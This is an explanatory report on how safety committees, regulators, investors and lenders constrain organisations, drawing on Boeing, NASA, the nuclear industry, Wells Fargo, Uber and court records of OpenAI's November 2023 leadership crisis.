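Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors in Delaware, where directors are liable for poor oversight only if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or knowingly ignored its warnings. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure for getting safety warnings from management. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead in *In re Boeing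 Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage a court takes the allegations as true, so the ruling was not a finding after a trial. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

The board had already created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. Boeing was also introducing a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that somebody has dealt with them. The Delaware ruling gave other boards good reason to set up similar committees, but it requires little of them. A committee that meets, receives reports and keeps minutes will usually protect the directors from this kind of lawsuit, even if it does little to improve passenger safety.

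A panel of outside experts, set up under a 2020 law, began reviewing Boeing in March 2023 and held more than 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024. The panel did most of its work before the door-plug accident, so its review is less open to hindsight bias than an ordinary accident investigation.

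The panel found that Boeing's documents broadly matched international standards, but many employees did not know about the safety system or doubted that it would last. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Employees distrusted the anonymity of the official reporting channel and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the system. Some managers could also investigate complaints from their own chain of command. A board committee depends on these channels, and many reports of problems were likely to be lost before they reached it.

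Boeing had also reorganised the roughly 1,000 employees who do work on the FAA's behalf, to protect them from pressure. The panel thought the new arrangement was better, but retaliation was still possible through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so their reporting lines had changed only "on paper".

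The panel also looked at executive pay. The board used a product safety measure in setting bonuses, but that measure accounted for only about 4% of the 2022 annual award. In August 2023 Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The pay formula is more useful evidence than the policy wording because it shows how much weight the board gave safety.

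On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off. Everyone survived. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton. Workers there had opened the plug in September 2023 so that nearby rivets could be repaired, but had not filled in the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists allowed to do so was working. Because there was no record, nobody inspected the work, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place.

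No board committee could have spotted one missing form, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's problems with removing parts were "repetitive and systemic" and that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix them. The NTSB also judged Boeing's safety management system inadequate in the two years before the accident. The crashes came from a flawed design and the door plug accident from sloppy factory work, so an organisation that had learned only to guard against design flaws could easily miss dangers in its factories. The expert panel noticed a similar gap. Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of product decisions but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety.

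After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. It also accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that by June 2025 both Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes, though investigators wanted both to get better at identifying manufacturing risks. Boeing made these improvements while the FAA was limiting its production, so it is hard to credit them to the board committee.

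### NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them the night before. The presidential commission that investigated found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion that night.

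The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority across the agency. NASA created the office within months. But most of the safety staff who worked on the shuttle stayed at NASA's field centres, and the shuttle programme paid for much of their work. In 1990 Congress's auditors warned that this arrangement compromised the safety staff's independence. NASA largely kept the arrangement, and it cut its safety staff as budgets tightened in the 1990s.

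In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes, and mission managers refused. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's safety organisation was not independent, because it relied on the shuttle programme for money and could not do its own detailed analysis. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little. Managers had in effect reversed the usual burden of proof by asking engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe.

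The office had direct access to the top of NASA but could still do little about a particular flight. After Columbia, NASA gave engineers and safety officials more independent funding and a clearer right to object. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of the danger from foam. Their written objections reached the administrator, Michael Griffin, in time, which was a big improvement on 2003. He overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight returned safely.

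The shuttle flew 87 times between the two disasters without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because disasters were rare throughout the program. The shuttle had two in 135 flights, or about one in 68. If every flight had carried exactly that risk, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

### The nuclear power industry

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

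Later that year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every couple of years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks inspecting each plant. INPO grades the plant and discusses the grade privately with the company's chief executive. It also shares incident reports to warn all the other plants about near misses.

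INPO cannot close a reactor, but a bad grade can be expensive and embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes the grades into account, and chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO in 1994, attributed its success to the companies' belief that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry, which gave each company a selfish reason to care how well its competitors ran their plants.

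American nuclear plants performed much better afterwards, and none has had another meltdown. Reactors shut themselves down unexpectedly about seven times per year of operation in 1980 and less than once by the late 1990s. The average plant produced less than 60% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% two decades later.

INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergencies, and financial incentives contributed too. When states deregulated electricity, many plants passed to owners who earned more only if their reactors kept running. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse at these plants and that some measures improved. Nuclear operators could make more money by preventing breakdowns, but an AI lab that delays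 a model usually gives up revenue.

INPO's influence also depended on the regulator, and its peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would act. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent a damning letter to the company's board, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

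The best-known miss came in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the regulator had been inspecting the plant while the hole was growing. INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential, which encourages plants to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often it misses such problems.

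### Wells Fargo

Employees of the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank fired about 5,300 people over five years. It already had a board risk committee, but in 2015 management told it about only 230 or so of the dismissals. Directors learned the full number in September 2016, when regulators announced penalties of $185 million, about three days' profit for the bank.

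Wells Fargo's chief executive resigned, its board appointed a separate chair and several directors left, but the Federal Reserve was not satisfied. In February 2018 the Fed prohibited the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had improved its governance and risk controls and an outside reviewer had checked the work. Unlike a one-time fine, the asset cap cost shareholders more every year that the problems continued. By early 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, had grown by about 70%, while Wells Fargo had hardly grown.

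Even so, reform was slow. Another chief executive left in 2019, and the board's chair resigned in 2020, shortly before she was due to testify to Congress about the bank's progress. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

The cap was more durable than board reforms often are, because nobody at Wells Fargo could vote to remove it. The board's first reforms had less than a year and a half to work before the cap arrived, which is too little time to conclude that they failed and the cap succeeded. A new chief executive from outside the bank and orders from other regulators probably helped the bank improve too. The main evidence that the cap worked is the Federal Reserve's own decision to lift it, which the Federal Reserve made while it was loosening other rules.

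### What the four cases can support

In the two cases that were more successful, outsiders could make poor safety or poor controls expensive for as long as the problem lasted. Nuclear operators faced pressure from their insurer, their peers and a regulator that could close a plant, and Wells Fargo faced the asset cap. At NASA, and at Boeing before 2024, the new safety bodies relied much more on the cooperation of the people they were supposed to restrain. OpenAI's SSC may have the same weakness to the extent that it relies on the company's staff for evidence.

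An outside regulator is not enough, because Boeing had one all along. The expert panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's own oversight team without consulting it. Frequent feedback could also explain the pattern. Nuclear plants and banks have many small failures, such as unplanned shutdowns and customer complaints, that inspectors can use to tell whether things are improving. A safety office trying to prevent rare catastrophes gets far less feedback. Four cases can't show whether outside pressure or frequent feedback made the difference.

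The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Suppose 200 companies set up safety committees after an accident. Half of the committees are good, and their companies have a 5% chance of another disaster in the next decade. The other half are useless, and their companies have a 10% chance. On average there will be 15 disasters, five of them at companies with good committees. Someone who studies only the disasters will read about 15 committees that failed and miss the 95 good ones whose companies had no further accident. After a crash, investigators also look much harder for a weak safety culture and generally find one.

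INPO and Wells Fargo have the opposite problem, because people cite them as successes after seeing the outcomes. The nuclear industry's record since 1979 would look much the same to an outside observer if the industry had simply been lucky.

The bank studies mostly avoid this bias because they cover a broad group of banks, including those where nothing dramatic happened. They are therefore the better guide to whether creating a committee makes an organisation safer, and they found little benefit when the law required one. The cases are more useful for working out why. At both Boeing and NASA, the problems were well below the committee or office at the top, in who paid the safety staff and what happened to their warnings.

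## How investors gain control when a company is in trouble

The Federal Reserve could stop Wells Fargo growing until the bank's controls improved. Investors and lenders have similar power over any company that needs their money, and companies tend to need it most when something has gone wrong. Unlike a regulator, investors and lenders use this power mainly to protect their own money.

### Why founders agree to lose control

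No contract can cover every decision a young company will face, so founders and investors also have to agree on who will decide the rest. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) explains why the two sides might leave control with the founder in good times and pass it to the investor in bad ones. In the paper's model, the investor wants only money, while the founder also enjoys *private benefits*, such as running the company and being known for it.

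Suppose a founder with no savings needs $30 million and offers an investor 90% of whatever the company is eventually worth. A year later, they must either sell the company or keep it independent. The year is equally likely to be good or bad, and the founder values independence at $10 million on top of any cash. This example is adapted from Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001).

| | Cash if they sell | Cash if they stay independent |
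|---|---|---|
| Bad year | $30 million | $10 million |
| Good year | $50 million | $42 million |

In a bad year, the founder and investor are jointly better off selling the company, because a sale brings in $20 million more than staying independent and the founder loses only $10 million worth of satisfaction. In a good year, a sale brings in just $8 million more, so they are jointly better off staying independent. But a founder who gets 10% of the cash would refuse to sell in either year, while an investor who gets no satisfaction from independence would want to sell in both.

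| Who decides | Investor's average return | Founder's average return, including independence |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, always | $23.4 million | $12.6 million |
| Investor, always | $36.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Founder in good years, investor in bad ones | $32.4 million | $8.6 million |

Nobody will put in $30 million to get back $23.4 million, so the founder can't keep full control. Sharing control is the best deal the founder can get, and the investor still makes a profit. If several investors are competing, one of them should accept it.

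The founder and investor could instead leave control with one side and bargain later. If the founder had control in a bad year, the investor could offer the founder $8 million to agree to a sale, but would then get back only $28.4 million on average, which is still too little. If the investor had control in a good year, the founder would have to pay $7.2 million to stop the sale, and the founder's whole stake would be worth $4.2 million.

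Hart points out that investors could take control in good times rather than bad, which might make sense if a successful company has outgrown its founder. Contracts may avoid this because founders would have less reason to work hard if they could lose their jobs by succeeding.

Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that in the original version of his model with Aghion, the founder and investor disagreed about the company's prospects, and the founder was usually more optimistic. Other economists persuaded Aghion and Bolton to use private benefits instead. The original version may fit AI labs better, since people there disagree about how dangerous an AI model is as well as about what they want.

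### When the harm falls on outsiders

The contract in the example is good for the founder and the investor, but its terms reflect only their interests. Suppose that in a bad year the only buyer plans to scrap the company's safety testing, which would cause $15 million of expected harm to the public. Including that harm, selling is worth $15 million and staying independent is worth $20 million. The founder and the investor would still sign the same contract, and the investor would still sell, because neither of them would bear the harm.

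The founder can also be the one who puts the public at risk. If staying independent in a good year exposed the public to $5 million of harm, a sale would be better for everyone taken together, but the founder would refuse to sell. Moving control therefore makes the public safer only if the new decision-maker prefers the safer choice. When an AI lab is short of cash, its investors may well not prefer that choice, because that is when a delayed release hurts them most.

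### What venture capital contracts contain

Real contracts have much in common with the theory. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) studied 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. Investors controlled a majority of the board in 25% of cases and founders did in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, so directors both sides had approved could settle a dispute.

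About 18% of the contracts gave investors control of the board if the company did badly. One gave them three more seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level, and another gave them a majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Shareholder votes could also shift, with investors holding a majority in 53% of cases if the founders met all their targets and in 69% if they missed them.

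Control moved away from investors when a company did well. In 95% of cases, their special shares would automatically convert to ordinary ones if the company listed on the stock market on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid. Until then, investors tended to gain control as the company raised more money. AI labs often raise enormous amounts, so this pattern may matter more for them than any single contract.

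The researchers already had a relationship with the 14 firms, which were probably better than average. The study also describes what the contracts allowed, but not how often investors used their powers.

### What lenders change

Lenders can gain power over a company without owning any of it. A bank loan usually comes with *covenants*, conditions such as a limit on the company's debt compared with its earnings. If the company breaks a covenant, the bank can demand the whole loan back at once, even if the company has made every payment on time.

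*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009), a draft of a study published in 2012, examined the breaches of loan covenants that listed American companies reported between 1996 and 2008. Nearly 40% of the companies broke a covenant at some point. Banks almost always waived the breach but asked for something in return. When Digital Generation Systems broke a limit on its debt in 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could invest in equipment and buildings.

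The chance that a company would force out its chief executive rose from about 1.5% a quarter before a breach to about 4% in the quarter after. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* gives the example of the doughnut company Krispy Kreme, which replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as a concession to its lenders. Companies typically grew by 10% in the year before a breach and shrank by 6% in the year after. Their cash flow recovered and their shares did better than expected, so shareholders seem to have benefited too.

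Companies that break covenants are already struggling, and many would have cut spending and changed leaders even without pressure from lenders. Nini and his colleagues adjusted for the accounting figures that covenants are based on, and found that the changes came right after the breach, although performance had been falling for a year or more. This is fairly good evidence that lenders caused at least some of the changes.

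Lenders also influence who sits on the board. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2017) found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a company breached its loan terms, and that most of the new directors had links to creditors. Such a director may be willing to challenge the chief executive, but might not be independent when safety would cost the lenders money.

According to *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, the cuts after a loan breach fall mainly on less productive sites and on operations outside the company's main business. This may be efficient, but the people who lose their jobs had no say in the loan. An AI lab's safety team could be vulnerable to the same kind of cuts because it brings in little revenue that a lender can see.

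### Replacing the founder

Start-ups that replace their founders are less likely to end in a profitable sale or stock market listing. This doesn't show that replacing founders is a mistake, because investors may do it mostly at companies that are already failing.

Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, avoided this problem by using changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for a time. Fourteen American states changed their rules between 1995 and 2016. When a state makes these agreements harder to enforce, experienced executives can change jobs more freely, so investors can find a replacement for the founder more easily, whether or not the start-up is in trouble. Comparing start-ups in this way, Ewens and Marx found that replacing the founder improved performance.

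The main weakness of this method is that the same laws affect everyone else a start-up might hire or lose. If recruiting good engineers also becomes easier, some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the founder. The study also measures success largely by whether investors got a profitable exit.

Results from Denmark are more mixed. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 start-ups and found that those that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but that the survivors grew considerably faster. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* used founders' early deaths, which have little to do with company performance, and found that more employees left afterwards, especially at older and larger start-ups. The risk of losing staff therefore gives a popular founder some protection against dismissal that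 doesn't depend on the contract.

### Uber in 2017

Investors have pressed founders to leave AI companies, including Stability AI, but the ride-hailing company Uber is a better-documented case. Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, had raised billions of dollars while keeping an unusual amount of control. Founders and early investors held shares with ten votes each, and in 2016 the investors had let him choose who would fill three new board seats.

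In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who had protected the man responsible. Other scandals followed, including news that Uber had used software to avoid city inspectors. The board asked Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate. In June it adopted all of his recommendations, which included an independent chair, more independent directors and fewer responsibilities for Kalanick, who went on leave.

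A week later, five investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark demanded that Kalanick resign for good. They had about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to win on their own. But Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 and would need to raise more money, which a public fight with its largest backers would have made harder. Kalanick resigned within hours.

But Kalanick remained a director and still controlled the three seats. In August Benchmark sued to take them back, saying it would never have agreed to them if it had known about Uber's problems. At the end of September Kalanick filled the last two without consulting the rest of the board. A few days later the board approved a settlement tied to an investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Under the settlement, every share would have one vote, the board would grow from 11 seats to 17, and Benchmark would drop its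 lawsuit once the deal closed.

When the deal closed in January 2018, SoftBank got about 15% of Uber and two board seats. SoftBank and its partners bought most of their shares from existing shareholders at about 30% below Uber's previous valuation.

These reforms strengthened oversight of Uber's chief executive because no one person could now dominate the board. Benchmark gave up its own extra votes, so power did not simply pass from the founder to his main opponent. The investors also gained financially, since Benchmark sold some of its shares for about $900 million and SoftBank bought in at a discount.

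The reforms had less effect on the safety of Uber's self-driving cars. In late 2017 Uber reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber's new chief executive had been in the job for less than seven months, so it would be unfair to expect him to have fixed everything. But the fight in 2017 had been about the founder's conduct and voting power, and winning it didn't require anyone to examine how Uber tested its cars.

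### Influence without a board seat

Uber's investors had votes and board seats, but people can also influence a company without either. At an AI lab there are at least five ways to do it:

- *Conditional funding*: an investor promises money in stages or attaches conditions to it, as some of OpenAI's investors did when they tied part of their funding to its restructuring. In about 15% of Kaplan and Stromberg's cases, investors held back some of the money at first.
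- *Consent rights*: a contract can require an investor's approval for a merger, a new share issue or a change to the charter. The investor can't run the company but can block a reform.
- *Supply of computing power*: a lab can't train or run its models without huge numbers of chips, and few companies can supply them. Altman said in 2023 that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review.
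- *Offers to hire the staff*: a rival or partner can threaten to take a lab's researchers without buying the lab, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023.
- *Employees' unsold shares*: staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. If a buyer threatens to withdraw, employees have a strong financial reason to demand whatever would bring the buyer back.

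Job offers from a partner and a fall in the value of employees' shares can reinforce each other. Employees are more tempted by an offer if they think their shares are about to become worthless, and the threat of a mass departure makes the shares worth less. Under such pressure, a board with full formal authority to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to enforce its decision.

### The argument about "superstakeholders"

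*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments under pressure from the stock market. Their remedies mostly weaken shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly tried to protect their boards from ordinary investors, but the chapter argues that the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and also provide something the lab can't do without.

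Paying employees in shares gives them more reason to favor risk. A salaried employee has good reason to prefer a stable company, since a failed gamble could mean losing the job and a successful one might bring only a modest raise. An employee with shares could become a millionaire if the gamble succeeds, and an AI researcher can easily find another job if it fails. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, according to the chapter, so its employees' shares nearly tripled in value.

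This explains why a board without shareholders might still give in to commercial pressure. But the chapter says its account of what happened at OpenAI is speculative, and money wasn't necessarily the main motive. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman or unconvinced by the board's explanation. Researchers who care about safety could likewise threaten to leave unless they get a stronger safety committee.

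The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the lab meets safety targets. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Such awards also usually depend on about three years of results, and some harms might take much longer to appear. Another proposal is for the lab to issue bonds that it need not repay if it keeps its social commitments, and to use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. There may not be many buyers for such bonds.

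### Investors lose from disasters too

Investors with a large stake in a lab have a financial reason to want it to avoid causing a disaster, since lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation could destroy the value of their shares. This is a good reason to expect them to support precautions against accidents that would mostly hurt the company, such as a leak of customers' data.

The objection is weaker for the worst accidents, because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Venture capital funds also rely on a few enormous successes and expect many of their other investments to fail, so they can tolerate the risk that any one company collapses. An investor like Microsoft has more to lose, because its own customers use the lab's models and might blame Microsoft for an accident.

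Taking power away from investors also has dangers. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission. According to their abstract, posted by LexBlog, the only earlier such experiment was at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended. A single case at an ice cream company is weak evidence about AI labs, but a guardian whom nobody can remove could still make bad decisions about safety.

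Investors could also use their power to strengthen safety checks. For example, a funding agreement might require outside testing before each major release and let the investor withhold the next payment if the lab skipped it. But an investor eager for a release might waive that requirement, just as banks routinely waive broken loan covenants in return for something they want more.

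## OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis in court records and messages

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor. By the following Tuesday night, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

Much of what is publicly known about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a charity he had given $38 million. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and brought out emails, text messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

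### What the directors knew before the crisis

OpenAI's main internal safety check in 2023 was the Deployment Safety Board, a review panel it ran jointly with Microsoft. The panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the panel's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds above which a model needed a review before its first release.

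Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, testified that the panel's methods became "less slapdash" over time (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v. Altman*). She still considered the panel fragile when lawyers questioned her for the trial. Part of the problem was technical. Toner said that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, so there is no settled way to test whether one is safe (Lopatto, 2026).

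The directors did not always hear about releases, let alone review them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. Altman called the launch a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the directors needed to know.

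Toner also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The release was apparently a 2022 test on users of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, one of the two companies that ran the check ignored it, and OpenAI's directors had no power over that company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* counts the episode among the warning signs that led to Altman's firing.

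The witnesses' accounts conflict most over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without the panel's review, and that Altman had told the directors it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department thought a new model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

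But TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a brief summary of Murati's testimony, reports that she made sure the model went through the panel anyway, which contradicts Toner. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had described the dispute in a memo to other directors, but he later admitted he didn't know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had opposed a review. Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

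It is unclear whether anyone skipped the review. But according to Murati, Altman and the head of the legal department gave her different answers about whether it was compulsory, and she had to find out for herself. The directors were in a worse position because they relied largely on Altman to tell them when a review was needed.

### Why the board fired Altman

In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". At the trial, Toner added that Altman had resisted the board's oversight. McCauley testified that directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra.

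Much of their evidence came from Sutskever. At the request of the board's independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, in a disappearing email. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

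Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened when several directors left in 2023 for various reasons. Of the six who remained, Altman and Brockman could be expected to vote against the dismissal, so the other four had to be unanimous. The board had always had the formal power to fire Altman, but by Sutskever's account it could use that power only after those directors left.

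The accusations were poorly investigated. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with Kwon or several other people named in it because it "didn't occur" to him. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. This doesn't show that the accusations were false, but it left the directors poorly prepared to defend their decision.

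Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related", and the law firm that later investigated the firing concluded that product safety was not the cause. But directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. Even if no particular product alarmed them, this loss of trust damages information, one of the six criteria for a working check.

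In the weeks before the firing, while board members were thinking about removing Altman, his side was also thinking about removing a director, Toner. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her it concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He testified that he discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it.

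### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman, whom the board had removed as a director, and several researchers resigned within hours.

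The directors needed the staff to accept their decision to fire Altman but gave them little reason to. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Murati's complaints had helped bring about the firing, so she could have explained it, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her role. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realise that her own position would decide it.

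By Saturday evening Microsoft had the papers ready to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., as soon as Washington State's registration office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they had yet to receive would cost about $25 billion. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

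The firing also put the employees' existing shares at risk. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. If OpenAI fell apart, employees who followed Altman to Microsoft would be spared much of the loss.

Over the weekend, the board looked for a way to resolve the crisis. Sutskever recalled a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were more receptive. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman.

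On Monday, staff sent the board a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft. More than 750 people eventually signed it, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although the board had needed his vote to remove Altman.

People may have signed for reasons other than trust in Altman or money. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Murati supported Altman's return because she believed the company might collapse, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

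When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The idea isn't absurd for a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity, since closing a dangerous lab might be the safest option. But if the board had refused to reinstate Altman, the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside the board's authority, and the directors might have been left in control of very little.

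Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's staff may have been weaker than it looked. Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing", and $25 billion was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. But the directors couldn't be sure he would back down, and he didn't want the staff to go to a competitor. By Tuesday the board had almost no effective authority, although its formal authority hadn't changed since Friday.

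### Microsoft and the new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman was negotiating the terms of his return, including who would sit on the board. He discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith. An early release of the messages hid many of the names, but GeekWire later reported on an unredacted version.

| Candidate | Reaction in the messages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no" | Not appointed |
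| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, and Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky", and Altman was willing to accept him | Appointed in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Appointed in March 2024 |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great", and Nadella agreed | Not appointed |

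Smith and Scott suggested many other people, mostly business executives, and Nadella also proposed Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox. The three men put forward at least eleven names, not counting Scott's half-serious offer to serve. Only Desmond-Hellmann, of those named, joined the board. The first new board consisted of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a software executive who became its chair.

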